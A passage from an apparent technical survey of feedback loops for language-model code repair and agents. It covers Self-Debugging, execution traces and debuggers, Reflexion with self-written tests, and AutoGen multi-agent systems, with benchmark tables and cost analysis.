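| MBPP, with tests | 9.4 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| MBPP, without tests | 4.8 | 1.6 | 3.6 |

Most of the improvement depends on tests. Once the model has the test results, an explanation adds an average of only 0.6 points across the eight combinations of model and benchmark. A self-written trace lowers scores by about half a point on average, with changes ranging from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 1.4.

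Much of the gain also comes from the simple message, which accounts for 8.9 of the 12.1 points Codex gained on TransCoder. The tests identify which programs need another attempt, and the model then retries them. Some of those retries would probably have succeeded even if the model had not seen the failed program.

Test output helps most when it reveals something specific. One C++ function subtracts the character '0' from another character, which is legal in C++ but causes a type error in Python. The model fixed this after seeing the error message, but not after the simple message. On TransCoder, over 30% of successful repairs involved differences between the two languages. On MBPP, more than 10% of the initial programs needed only a different argument order or type, so the test supplied details missing from the task description.

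Explanation is more useful when there are no tests. When Codex had to judge its MBPP programs without explaining them, its score fell from 61.4% to 57.6%, presumably because it broke some that were already correct. With explanations, the score rose to 64.4% instead. Having Codex explain the C++ code before translating it also raised accuracy by 2–3 points, without any repair loop.

### The sample-efficiency claim

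According to the abstract, Self-Debugging can also match or beat baselines that generate more than ten times as many programs. The strongest support comes from Spider, where one program plus repair matched the baseline with 16 samples. Repair starting from eight programs beat the baseline with 32, four times as many. On TransCoder, one program plus repair beat the baseline with five samples and came close to the one with ten.

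These comparisons count only the initial programs, not the revised programs, explanations and verdicts, which also use tokens. If a query takes 60 tokens and the explanations and verdict take 300, then one query, one round of explanation and one revision take 420 output tokens, compared with 960 for sixteen queries. On these made-up but plausible figures, the reduction is about twofold instead of sixteenfold. The model also has to explain and judge queries that were right the first time, because Spider has no tests to identify them.

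On TransCoder, programs that pass the tests need no repair, so only the failures require extra model calls. But a baseline that draws fresh samples could also stop at the first program that passes, which would reduce the number of samples it needs. A fair comparison has to give both methods the same tests and token budget, as later experiments on repair do.

### Is it still a single attempt?

In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) object that Self-Debugging relies on ground-truth tests, so its scores don't qualify as pass@1. A model that retries after seeing results from the grading tests has had more than one attempt. Their own method retries using written lessons from failed attempts, and for programming tasks it uses tests the model writes itself.

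The objection applies fully to TransCoder, where the same ten tests guide the repair and determine the score. It applies partly to MBPP, where the model repairs against one of the three grading tests but must also pass two it has not seen. It does not apply to Spider or to the runs without tests.

Even on TransCoder, the method could be reasonable in practice, because someone translating a C++ program can usually run the original to find out what the Python version should return. But the baseline for the repaired score had only one attempt. A fairer baseline would sample several programs and keep one that passes the tests.

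### Recorded variable values

A failed test shows that the result is wrong but often not where the program went wrong. *DebugRepair* (2026) gives an example from a Java charting library. The code correctly raises an input of −0.5 to the legal minimum of 0, but the next line uses the original value and calculates a colour of −127. The exception reports only an illegal argument, and a careless patch might hide it while still using the wrong variable. Printing the input, the corrected value and the colour makes the mistake obvious.

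Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, express this in terms of information. Let L be the faulty line, b the pass-or-fail verdict, y the program's output and τ a full record of its variables. If I(L; x) is the number of bits that x reveals about L, then

I(L; b) ≤ I(L; y) ≤ I(L; τ)

Finding one faulty line among 32 equally likely ones takes five bits, and a pass/fail verdict provides at most one. This gap is only an upper limit on how much an execution trace could help, because a model that has the program and the failing input could, in principle, work out the trace itself. A recorded trace mainly saves the model from simulating the code. That can help a lot, because a model that gets each step right 98% of the time has only a 36% chance of simulating 50 steps without an error. Recorded traces should help less as models get better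 at simulating code.

The evidence that traces beat plain error messages is mixed. *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (Haque, Babkin and colleagues, 2025) compared the two using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three sets of faulty programs. Recorded traces produced more correct fixes than error messages in only two of the six combinations of model and dataset, both with GPT-4, by 1.8 and 2.9 points. Traces that the model wrote itself, modelled on Self-Debugging, came last in five combinations, once by 0.1 points, and first in the other. On two of the three datasets, failed repairs tended to have longer traces than successful ones.

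Adnan and Kuhn started with tasks that four Qwen2.5 models had failed to repair in five rounds with ordinary error messages. They allowed up to six new calls per task, either for a new repair loop with traces (variable values written into the code as comments) or for six fresh samples. On BigCodeBench, the loop with traces solved 299 of 1,014 tasks and fresh sampling solved 227. (The abstract gives 26.7% for traces, but 299 of 1,014 is 29.5%.) On LiveCodeBench, which has competition-style problems, fresh sampling was slightly ahead, solving 29 of 449 tasks against 22 for the loop.

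This doesn't show that traces work better than error messages, because the ordinary loop was not run a second time. Any new run would solve some of these tasks by luck, and the first program in the new loop, written before the model saw a trace, already solved 9.5% of the BigCodeBench tasks. The traces did make the models less likely to resubmit an identical program, which happened 8% of the time on BigCodeBench, down from 28%.

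Adnan and Kuhn also give a test of whether longer feedback saves tokens. If it makes each call ρ times as long, it must reduce the number of calls by a fraction greater than 1 − 1/ρ. On BigCodeBench, showing one trace made calls 15% longer, so it had to reduce the number of calls by more than 13%, and it reduced them by 16%. On LiveCodeBench it reduced them by only 3%, and total token use rose by 17%. Showing traces for every failed test, instead of just the first, used more tokens and solved fewer tasks on all three benchmarks.

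Current models may need little of this help on short programs. Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, planted 610 one-line faults in LeetCode solutions and asked Sol 6.1, Luna 6 and Qwen 3.8 to find them. From the code and task description alone, the models found 98.2–99.9% of the faults. After the researchers rewrote the programs to make them harder to follow, the models still found 96.7–99.9%. Instructing them to run the code and use a debugger added at most 2.1 percentage points on the rewritten programs and used 15 to 27 times as many tokens. Luna 6 found 98.2% of those faults with 3,300 tokens per program when the tools were optional, and 98.8% with 55,000 when told to use them. The study tested whether models could find the faulty line, but not whether they could repair it.

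### Debuggers in larger codebases

Runtime information could matter more in a repository, where the model can't simulate everything. An interactive debugger such as Python's pdb lets the user pause a program, step through it and inspect variables. *debug-gym* (Yuan, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gave pdb to agents working on SWE-bench Lite. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 37.2% to 48.4% and o3-mini's from 8.5% to 22.1%, while GPT-4o's fell from 19.1% to 17.2%. However, the agents without pdb could run the tests but no other code, so the gains may come simply from being able to run other code.

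*Pdb or Not to Be* (Magnuson, Kitanidis and Lee, 2026) addressed this by comparing pdb with an ordinary shell, in which an agent can run scripts and print variables. Each agent ran three times on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *Empowering Autonomous Debugging Agents with Efficient Dynamic Analysis* (Xiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used the same benchmark to test a tool that returns a record of one whole function call, including its arguments, the lines it executed, the variables they changed and the return value. The first two rows below come from Magnuson and colleagues, and the third from Xiang and colleagues.

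| Resolve rate (%) | Shell | pdb, no shell | Shell and pdb | Shell and function records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 56.7 | 40.3 | 57.9 | – |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 56.7 | 49.6 | 58.1 | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.0 | – | 55.8 | 63.8 |

Replacing the shell with pdb made both models much worse, and adding pdb to the shell made little difference to any of the three. In a single-run pilot by Magnuson and colleagues, Nemotron had scored slightly higher with pdb than with the shell, but this lead disappeared in the three-run experiment. A second run with the shell helped more than a run with pdb. For GPT-OSS, two shell runs solved 64.7% of tasks at least once, compared with 60.0% for one run of each.

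With function records, Claude solved 44 more of the 500 tasks, a gain of 8.8 points. This added $0.26 per task, or about $3 per additional fix. Adding pdb cost $0.60 more per task and solved only four more tasks, or about $75 per additional fix. The likely reason for the difference is that pdb reveals very little per call. The agent needs a model call each time it steps forward a line, and Claude gave up on 53% of its 191 attempts to debug this way. A function record delivers the same kind of information in one reply. The weaker Qwen3-32B gained only 2.2 points from function records. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so newer models may benefit less.

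## Reflexion: retrying with written lessons from failed attempts

In Reflexion, a model that fails a task writes a short account of what went wrong and what to do differently, then starts again with that text in its prompt. Shinn and colleagues call this verbal reinforcement learning. Unlike ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights in response to good and bad results, Reflexion changes only the prompt. Self-Debugging also feeds failures back to the model, but only to revise a program. Reflexion can restart other tasks too, including a ReAct run with dozens of steps.

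### The algorithm and its calls

Reflexion has three parts, which can all be the same language model with different prompts. The actor attempts the task, the evaluator scores the attempt, and the self-reflection model writes a lesson if the attempt failed. They work together as follows:

1. The actor runs trial t with any stored lessons in its prompt. This produces a trajectory τₜ, the record of its actions and their results.
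2. The evaluator computes a score rₜ from τₜ, often just pass or fail. The loop ends if the trial passed.
3. The self-reflection model reads the trajectory, the score and the earlier lessons, and writes a new lesson.
4. A script adds the lesson to the memory, drops the oldest one if the memory is full, and resets the task for the next trial.

The memory holds one to three lessons so that the prompt fits in the model's context window. Shinn and colleagues used three for games and questions, and one for code. The evaluator can be a comparison with the correct answer, a hand-written rule, another prompt to a language model, or tests that the model wrote.

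If each trial takes s calls and a script evaluates the result, n trials take n·s + (n − 1) calls, with one reflection between consecutive trials. In a game with 30 calls per trial, reflection adds only about 3%, and most of the extra calls come from playing again. For a question that the model answers in one call, reflection nearly doubles the number of calls. For code, the model first writes tests and a program, which takes two calls if it writes all the tests at once. Each repair round takes two more, one for the lesson and one for the new program.

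### The mug and the desk lamp

In one of the paper's examples, from the household text game ALFWorld, the agent has to examine a mug with a desk lamp. In the first trial it searches six drawers, then goes to desk 1, which holds both a mug and a lamp. It takes the mug but overlooks the lamp, and walks to desk 2. Desk 2 has no lamp, but the agent writes that it has found one and tries twice to switch it on. Nothing happens, and the trial fails.

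The agent then writes that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that it will go there next time. In the second trial it goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug, switches on the lamp and succeeds. If the agent walked to each drawer and opened it, the first trial took 23 calls, the reflection took one, and the second trial took five.

The diagnosis was partly wrong. The agent picked up the mug first in the successful trial too, so the order didn't matter. The useful part was the lamp's location, which the game had already revealed and which stayed the same after the reset. Such a lesson helps much less if the next attempt takes place in a different room.

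Reflexion discards its lessons when it moves to another task, so a wrong lesson can affect only later attempts at the same task. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) warns that in a long-running agent, a wrong lesson could influence thousands of later decisions. One remedy it describes is to make the agent cite specific past events to support each lesson.

### Results on games, questions and shopping

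Shinn and colleagues ran a GPT-3 agent on 134 ALFWorld games. A rule ended a trial if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same result, or took more than 30 actions. With Reflexion, the agent solved 130 games within 12 trials. An agent that restarted without lessons stopped improving between trials six and seven and finished about 22 percentage points behind.

Reflexion's headline gain on 100 HotpotQA questions was about 20 points. For ReAct agents, the gain ranged from 12 points with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 25 points with the older text-davinci-003. In a separate test where the model was given the relevant passages, showing it the previous failed attempt helped, and adding a written lesson improved the score by another 8 points.

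Reflexion failed on WebShop, the simulated shopping site. Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials on 100 requests because the scores weren't improving and the lessons weren't useful. They suggest that the shop's search engine required more varied attempts than the agent made.

In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) retested Reflexion with newer models, all small or inexpensive. They compared it with plain retry, in which the agent starts again without lessons. Both methods shared the first trial and had up to six trials in total. MiniWoB, the other benchmark, consists of small tasks on web pages.

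| Tasks solved within six trials (%) | MiniWoB, plain retry | MiniWoB, Reflexion | WebShop, plain retry | WebShop, Reflexion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 87.3 | 88.9 | 45.0 | 51.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 82.5 | 85.9 | 39.0 | 55.0 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 82.5 | 81.2 | 50.0 | 46.0 |

Reflexion did better in four of the six comparisons and worse in two. Only the 16-point gain for GPT-5.4 nano on WebShop is clearly larger than chance would explain. Both methods had the same number of trials, but not the same number of calls or tokens.

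Bai and colleagues also retested Reflexion on ALFWorld and HotpotQA, using GPT-4o-mini. On HotpotQA, Reflexion led plain retry by one or two points in trials two to four but finished at 49%, compared with 50% for plain retry. Plain retry had started at 36%, so it recovered 14 questions without any lessons. In the original experiment it had recovered none, which made Reflexion's gain look larger.

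In the ALFWorld rerun, Reflexion solved 76.1% of the games and plain retry solved 74.6%. Each solved games that the other missed, 15 for Reflexion and 13 for plain retry. Lessons made the agent less likely to repeat a failed sequence of actions exactly (about 11% of later trials with lessons and 38% without), but most of the new sequences also failed.

A lesson that steers the agent away from one mistake can therefore also steer it away from a solution it would have found by chance. Hiding the lessons in a random quarter of trials gave the highest ALFWorld score, 81.3%, although its final lead over Reflexion was within the margin of error. Bai and colleagues then had a model list several possible approaches after each failure and divide the remaining trials among them. This beat plain retry in all six comparisons with newer models, by 1.6 to 17 points, though two of the gains could be due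 to chance.

### Knowing when to retry

On HotpotQA, Reflexion compared each answer with the correct one and retried only when the answer was wrong. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, object that someone who already has the correct answer has little reason to ask a model. They tested up to two rounds of self-correction, with and without using the correct answer to decide whether to retry. Without it, the model had to review its answer and decide whether to change it.

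| Accuracy (%) | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: first answer | 75.9 | 75.8 | 26.0 |
| Retrying only wrong answers | 84.3 | 89.7 | 29.0 |
| Two rounds without the signal | 74.7 | 41.8 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4: first answer | 95.5 | 82.0 | 49.0 |
| Retrying only wrong answers | 97.5 | 85.5 | 59.0 |
| Two rounds without the signal | 89.0 | 80.0 | 43.0 |

Without the correctness signal, self-correction took five calls instead of one and lowered every score. The signal limits revision to wrong answers, so the score can't fall, and even guessing can raise it. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so guessing among the untried ones after each failure would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to about 87.9% in two rounds. The reported score with the signal is 89.7%, only about 1.8 points higher.

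Huang and colleagues conclude that the models can't reliably judge their own reasoning. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that most of the models it tested missed errors in their own output that they corrected when the errors came from someone else.

Self-assessment can also fail by never triggering a retry. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, ran Reflexion on maths problems without revealing the correct answers. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, judged all its answers correct, so it never reflected. Mirzaei then forced the models to reflect and retry three times, and even the 7-billion-parameter model did worse than a majority vote over answers that used the same number of tokens in total.

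This criticism applies to some of Reflexion's results more than others. In ALFWorld, the rule for ending a trial doesn't reveal the solution, and an agent could use the same rule in practice. For code, Huang and colleagues accept that tests can be a valid outside signal if the task description specifies what the program should do, but in Reflexion the model wrote its own tests.

### Code and self-written tests

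For each programming task, the model in Reflexion writes a set of tests, and a script keeps up to six that are valid code. If the program fails any of them, the model writes a lesson and tries again. Shinn and colleagues used GPT-4 and reported these scores:

| Tasks solved (%) | One program | Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80 | 91 |
| HumanEval, 50 hard problems in Rust | 60 | 68 |
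| MBPP, Python | 80 | 77 |
| MBPP, Rust | 71 | 75 |
| LeetCode, 40 hard problems in Python | 7.5 | 15 |

The last gain is only three more problems solved. None of the scores accounts for the cost of the extra calls, which other researchers later measured in dollars.

Reflexion gained 11 points on HumanEval but lost 3 on MBPP in the same programming language. Shinn and colleagues attribute the difference to false passes, in which a wrong program passes the tests the model wrote. Of the programs that passed, 1% were wrong on HumanEval and 16% on MBPP. Many of the programs that failed the tests were correct, 40% on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP.

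These percentages make it possible to work out what happens to 100 programs. Let p be the share that passes the self-written tests. On HumanEval, 99% of the passing programs and 40% of the failing ones are right, and the overall share of correct programs is 80%:

0.99p + 0.40(1 − p) = 0.80

This gives p ≈ 0.68. The same calculation for MBPP gives p = 0.84.

| Out of 100 programs | HumanEval | MBPP |
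|---|---|---|
| Right, and pass | 67 | 71 |
| Wrong, but pass (false passes) | 1 | 13 |
| Right, but fail (false alarms) | 13 | 9 |
| Wrong, and fail | 19 | 7 |

On HumanEval, 19 of the 20 wrong programs failed the tests and went to repair. On MBPP only 7 did, so even perfect repair could not have raised the score above 87%. Nine correct MBPP programs also failed the tests and went to repair, where the model could break them. The final score was 77%, so the model must have broken at least three more programs than it fixed. These counts assume that the published percentages describe the first programs, which the paper does not specify.

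False passes alone don't explain the loss, because the Rust version of MBPP had the same 16% rate and still gained 4 points. GPT-4 made more mistakes in Rust, and by the same calculation about 19 wrong programs per 100 would have reached repair there. With more wrong programs to fix, the loop could break a few correct ones and still raise the score.

Shinn and colleagues argue that false alarms do less harm than false passes, because a model may identify a test as wrong and keep its program. But the lower score on MBPP suggests that the model often failed to identify wrong tests.

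*Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation* (Chen, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reports that Reflexion checked programs against the benchmark's hidden tests before repairing them. If this check kept correct programs out of the repair loop, it gave Reflexion an unfair advantage. However, Reflexion lowered the MBPP score, which could not have happened if every correct program had been kept out, unless the baseline came from a separate run. The protection may therefore have been incomplete.

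### Tests and reflection work together

Shinn and colleagues removed the tests and the reflections separately on the 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 solved 60% of them when it wrote one program per problem. Reflection without tests reduced this to 52%, because the model had no way to check whether its program was correct and kept editing programs that already were. Tests without written reflections left the score at 60%, and using both raised it to 68%. The drop and the gain are each only four problems, so a second run could give different results.

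In the Self-Debugging experiments, by contrast, written explanations added very little once the model had results from the benchmark's own tests. A written reflection may help more when the model must also work out whether a test is wrong, but the Rust experiment is too small to establish this.

Reflexion also depends on a capable model. StarChat-beta, a weaker open model, solved an average of 26% of HumanEval over eight runs, both with and without Reflexion. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found a similar limit in small code models. Written reflections made them about a third less likely to produce a nearly identical program, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model still scored 6.1 points lower than with fresh sampling. The 7-billion-parameter model only matched fresh sampling, while writing 2.5 times as many tokens.

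### Why better models can get worse advice from their tests

Chen, Tao and colleagues tested repair with four models newer than the original GPT-4. Each model wrote ten tests per problem, then had two rounds to repair its program using the details of any failures. They repeated the experiment with the benchmark's tests instead. They scored the programs on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, versions of HumanEval and MBPP with many more tests.

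| Tasks solved (%) | HumanEval+: first program | Benchmark's tests | Self-written tests | MBPP+: first program | Benchmark's tests | Self-written tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 92.1 | 85.4 | 76.5 | 83.1 | 76.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.0 | 94.5 | 79.3 | 77.0 | 86.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 73.8 | 81.7 | 67.1 | 71.2 | 78.6 | 63.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 81.7 | 84.1 | 75.6 | 70.6 | 74.3 | 69.0 |

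Repair helped every model when the tests were reliable. With self-written tests, it lowered seven of the eight scores and left the other unchanged.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly wrote a function that finds the last element in a list that is smaller than the one before it. It then wrote a test that expected 1 when the correct result was 4. The function failed this test, and GPT-4o tried to fix it by changing a correct condition.

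On HumanEval, about 90% of GPT-4o's expected outputs were right, but all ten were right for only 59% of problems. For the other models, all ten were right for 44% to 58% of problems across the two benchmarks. With 20 tests instead of ten, GPT-4o's expected outputs were all right for only 48% of HumanEval problems, and its score after one repair fell slightly further.

False alarms also become more common as the first programs improve. Let a be the share of first programs that are right, f the chance that the tests reject a correct program, and d the chance that they reject a wrong one. The share of rejected programs that are actually right is then

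a·f / (a·f + (1 − a)·d)

Reflexion's HumanEval figures imply f ≈ 0.16 and d ≈ 0.97. With a = 0.80, the formula gives the reported result that 40% of rejected programs were correct. If a model got 95% of its first programs right but its tests had the same f and d, that share would rise to about 76%. Better models therefore need more reliable tests, or need to consider more readily that a failed test may itself be wrong.

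The opposite holds on hard problems, where most rejected programs are wrong. GPT-4o's score on the competition problems in LiveCodeBench rose from 46.0% to 48.0% after two rounds of repair with self-written tests. It rose slightly more, to 49.1%, when the feedback contained only the fact that the program had failed, which also left out the wrong expected outputs. The other three models still scored lower after repair, mainly because they broke working programs for the easy problems.

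The formula also helps explain why Menet and colleagues saw such a large gain from self-written tests on LeetCode. Only 18.6% of Qwen3's first programs there were correct, so false alarms would have been rare.

Chen, Tao and colleagues also tried showing the models a record of the variable values during a run, without an expected output, and having them judge from it whether the program was correct. This avoided most of the damage and raised all four models' LiveCodeBench scores, though by no more than 1.6 points. All these results are for short, self-contained programs, so they don't show how useful an agent's own tests are in a large repository.

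### Reflection in current models

Current reasoning models already review their work before answering, though this review brings in no outside information. *First Try Matters* (2025) compared the first candidate answer in a model's reasoning with its final answer on maths problems, and concluded that getting the first one right matters most. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

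In *DecompGym*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested reflection after outside feedback. They asked 12 GPT, Claude and Gemini models to write solvers for 81 optimisation problems, using a prescribed method that splits each problem into smaller parts. A solver had to run, give a valid answer close to the best possible one, and use the method correctly. An AI judge read the code to check the method and explained any rejection.

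The first attempt succeeded in 853 of 972 cases, and GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol needed no retries. In the other 119 cases, the researchers compared a fresh attempt with one that followed a written diagnosis. One retry solved 94 cases with reflection and 67 without. After ten attempts in total, reflection had solved 117 and fresh attempts 110, so the main advantage of reflection was that it solved cases in fewer attempts.

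Reflection worked best when the feedback identified the defect. After the judge rejected a solver's method, the next attempt with reflection succeeded in 41 of 44 cases. When the answer was valid but not good enough, the model was told only to improve it and had to work out for itself why it fell short. The next attempt succeeded in 25 of 64 of these cases.

The comparison doesn't isolate the value of writing a lesson, because the retries with reflection also received the previous program and the judge's explanation, and the fresh attempts didn't. One model also accounted for much of the gain. Claude Sonnet 5 repeatedly presented its answer as the best possible without proving it, and the judge rejected those solvers. When Cheng and colleagues counted such cases as successes, reflection's lead after one retry fell from 27 cases to 8.

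Reflection raised token use for nine of the eleven models with comparable counts. For GPT-6 Luna, the average rose from about 200,000 to 254,000 tokens per task, and the number of tasks solved within ten attempts rose from 77 to 80. Across all 81 tasks, that is roughly 1.5 million extra tokens per additional task solved. Claude Sonnet 5 used 27% more tokens with reflection. It solved 78 tasks instead of 61 within three attempts, but only one more within ten, 80 instead of 79. Its average working time fell from 121 to 108 seconds per task.

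## AutoGen: feedback passed between conversing agents

AutoGen (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) is a framework for building feedback loops and has no repair algorithm of its own. It treats each part of a loop as an agent that sends and receives messages. A language model, a person or a tool such as a Python interpreter can produce an agent's replies. Developers can build something close to ReAct or Self-Debugging, or add more models that plan, criticise or check. Each added model means more calls, so the larger system has to do better than a single model with the same budget.

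### One exchange, step by step

The simplest AutoGen system has two agents. The assistant agent uses a language model to write code. The user proxy agent stands in for the user. It can ask a human for input, and otherwise it runs any code in the assistant's message and sends back the output. Each agent replies automatically to every message until a stopping condition is met.

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 has to simplify √160/√252 × √245/√108.

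| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| The user proxy sends the problem | None |
| The assistant writes a short program using SymPy, a Python library for exact algebra | One model call |
| The user proxy runs the program and returns exit code 0 with the output `5*sqrt(42)/27` | One code run |
| The assistant replies with the word TERMINATE, which ends the conversation | One model call |

If r programs fail before one works, the exchange takes r + 2 model calls, with r + 1 to write the programs and one to end the conversation. In that last call, the model generates only one word but must process the whole conversation as input. Developers can also cap the user proxy's automatic replies at N, which limits the assistant to N + 1 calls because the opening message doesn't count as a reply.

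Exit code 0 means only that the program ran without crashing. AutoGen's standard prompt tells the model to fix errors and to write TERMINATE when the task is complete, so the model has to judge whether the output is right. In one of three runs on a number theory problem, the code produced a wrong answer and AutoGen returned it.

The model can also fail to stop. Wu and colleagues ran a pilot with 12 tasks, such as working out the best possible profit on Apple shares over the past 30 days. With GPT-3.5, the two-agent system averaged 9.9 calls per task and solved eight tasks, but it failed to terminate on nine, so at least five conversations solved the task but did not end properly. A group chat with an engineer, a critic, a code executor and a user proxy solved nine tasks, averaged 5.3 calls and always stopped. With GPT-4, the group solved 11 tasks with an average of 4.5 calls, and the two-agent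 system solved nine with 6.8. The larger group made fewer calls in this pilot, probably partly because it stopped on time, which a stricter stopping rule in ordinary code might also achieve.

### What the applications compare

On the 5,000 competition-style maths problems in the MATH test set, the two-agent system with GPT-4 solved 69.48% and GPT-4 alone solved 55.18%. In the two-agent system, the model wrote programs instead of only reasoning in words, a computer did the algebra, and the model could revise its work after seeing the output. It also normally made at least two calls instead of one. To separate the value of the loop from these other changes, one would need to compare it with running a single program without repair, and with a vote over several GPT-4 answers.

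Wu and colleagues also tested 120 of the hardest problems, 20 from each of six topics. AutoGen did better than ChatGPT with either Code Interpreter or the Wolfram Alpha plugin. A three-agent debate without code execution and a ReAct agent from the LangChain library that ran Python both did worse than GPT-4 alone, so neither adding agents nor running code was enough by itself to beat GPT-4. On the square-root problem, the LangChain agent's program used ordinary decimal arithmetic and returned 1.2001… instead of an exact expression.

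For the household game ALFWorld, Wu and colleagues paired an assistant with an executor that carried out its actions. With GPT-3.5, this system had an average success rate of 54% over three attempts, the same as ReAct with an older model, text-davinci-003. The executor replaced each reply with the most similar valid command, which protects against the formatting failures that other researchers later found when using ReAct.

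Adding a third agent, the grounding agent, raised the average to 69%. It reminds the assistant of basic rules, such as having to take an object before examining it, at the start and whenever the assistant chooses the same action three times in a row. Wu and colleagues chose these rules after studying failed games, so the gain comes from human knowledge of the task, delivered at useful moments. It is weak evidence about whether a second model would make a good critic. Putting the same rules in the assistant's prompt might have achieved much of the gain with only two agents.

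The optimisation application, OptiGuide, comes closer to testing an independent critic. It answers questions about supply chains, such as what would happen if a supplier could not ship to a particular coffee roastery. A Writer model produces code, a Safeguard model checks whether it is safe, and a Commander agent runs it and sends the result to the Writer to explain. If the Commander needs no model calls, a question takes three calls, plus two for every program that the Safeguard rejects or that fails to run.

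Wu and colleagues compared this with one agent that both wrote and checked the code, on 100 tasks, half of them unsafe. Separating the two jobs raised the F1 score for identifying unsafe code by 8% with GPT-4 and 35% with the weaker GPT-3.5. F1 combines the share of unsafe programs caught with the share of flagged programs that were actually unsafe. The comparison doesn't show whether the gain came from the separate role or the extra call, and it measures safety, not whether the answers were right.

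In a small user study, an expert programmer put ten questions to OptiGuide and to ChatGPT with Code Interpreter. Both answered eight correctly, but OptiGuide took about 1.5 minutes per question and Code Interpreter took over 4.5 minutes. Code Interpreter could not run the optimisation software, so the programmer had to copy the code and run it by hand. Most of the time saved came from automating the loop.

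### Single agents and teams at equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team, using the same tools, prompts and limit on total steps. They count one model working in a single loop as one agent, even if it uses tools. By that definition, AutoGen's assistant and user proxy together count as one agent, because only the assistant calls a model.

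In an independent team, the agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A centralised team has an orchestrator that assigns and checks the work, and a hybrid team has one too but also lets the agents message each other. The next table shows averages over eight or nine models. A few of the scores were calculated from the reported percentage changes.

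| Success (%) | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 (centralised) | about 55 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 (decentralised) | about 21 |
| Office tasks | 62.9 | 66.4 (decentralised) | about 56 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2 | 51.1 (hybrid) | 44.4 |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4 | 35.0 (independent) | 27.8 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 (hybrid) | 17.0 |

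The financial questions divide naturally between agents, because one can read company filings while another follows the news, but the Minecraft tasks do not. A single agent makes a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although all of them could already see the inventory.

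On SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark closest to code repair, no team beat the single agent. But each model attempted only 20 tasks with each design, so the hybrid team trailed by fewer than two of 160 attempts. The independent team trailed by about 12. These results give no reason to use a team, though they don't rule out a small benefit.

| Average over all benchmarks | One agent | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
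|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (%) | 46.6 | 37.0 | 47.7 | 46.3 | 45.2 |
| Turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Success relative to tokens used (one agent = 100) | 100 | 63 | 35 | 32 | 20 |

Kim and colleagues report matching the systems at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial, but that match can't have covered all tokens. The centralised team succeeded about as often as the single agent but had a third as many successes per token, which implies that it used about three times as many tokens. The teams may therefore have used more tokens than the single agent and still shown no overall advantage.

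They also estimated dollar costs, excluding the coding and command-line benchmarks. Where hybrid teams raised the success rate, each extra percentage point cost about $0.008 per trial with OpenAI's models and $0.024 with Anthropic's.

Kim and colleagues suggest that teams of agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This threshold is best used as a rule of thumb, because the office tasks are an exception and the statistical evidence weakened when the analysis allowed for similarities between results from the same benchmark.

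*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single model with five kinds of team under equal limits on reasoning tokens. All of them answered questions that require several facts, without tools. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single model averaged 41.8% and the best team, a debate, averaged 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the gap between the single model and the best team shrank to 0.3 points. Teams had a clear lead only with 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning. The limits were not always equal in practice. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote about twice as much visible reasoning when it worked as a sequence of agents as when it worked alone, but it still answered fewer questions correctly.

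Their explanation uses information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M the messages that agents write from it. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I(Y; C) is the amount of information that C contains about Y. A summary can't contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. The inequality assumes that the messages depend only on C. When a user proxy runs a program, it adds a result that was not in C, so this argument does not count against execution feedback. But a single agent can run the same program, so execution gives no reason to add a second model either.

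### When separate agents are worth their messages

A single agent may not use all of its context well. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, a sequence of agents did better than a single model, so separate contexts may help when the material is badly corrupted. The single model stayed ahead when they added irrelevant sentences instead.

Separate contexts can also save tokens. In the first section's example, one agent reads 480,000 tokens over 20 turns. If k agents share the T turns equally and each reads only its own history, the total for a prompt of P tokens and d new tokens per turn becomes

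T·P + d·T(T − k)/(2k)

Four agents would read 180,000 tokens if none needed anything from the others. But in an AutoGen group chat, a manager broadcasts each message to every agent, so each speaker reads the whole conversation and the saving disappears. The manager also uses a model to choose the next speaker, which roughly doubles the input if that model reads the full history every time.

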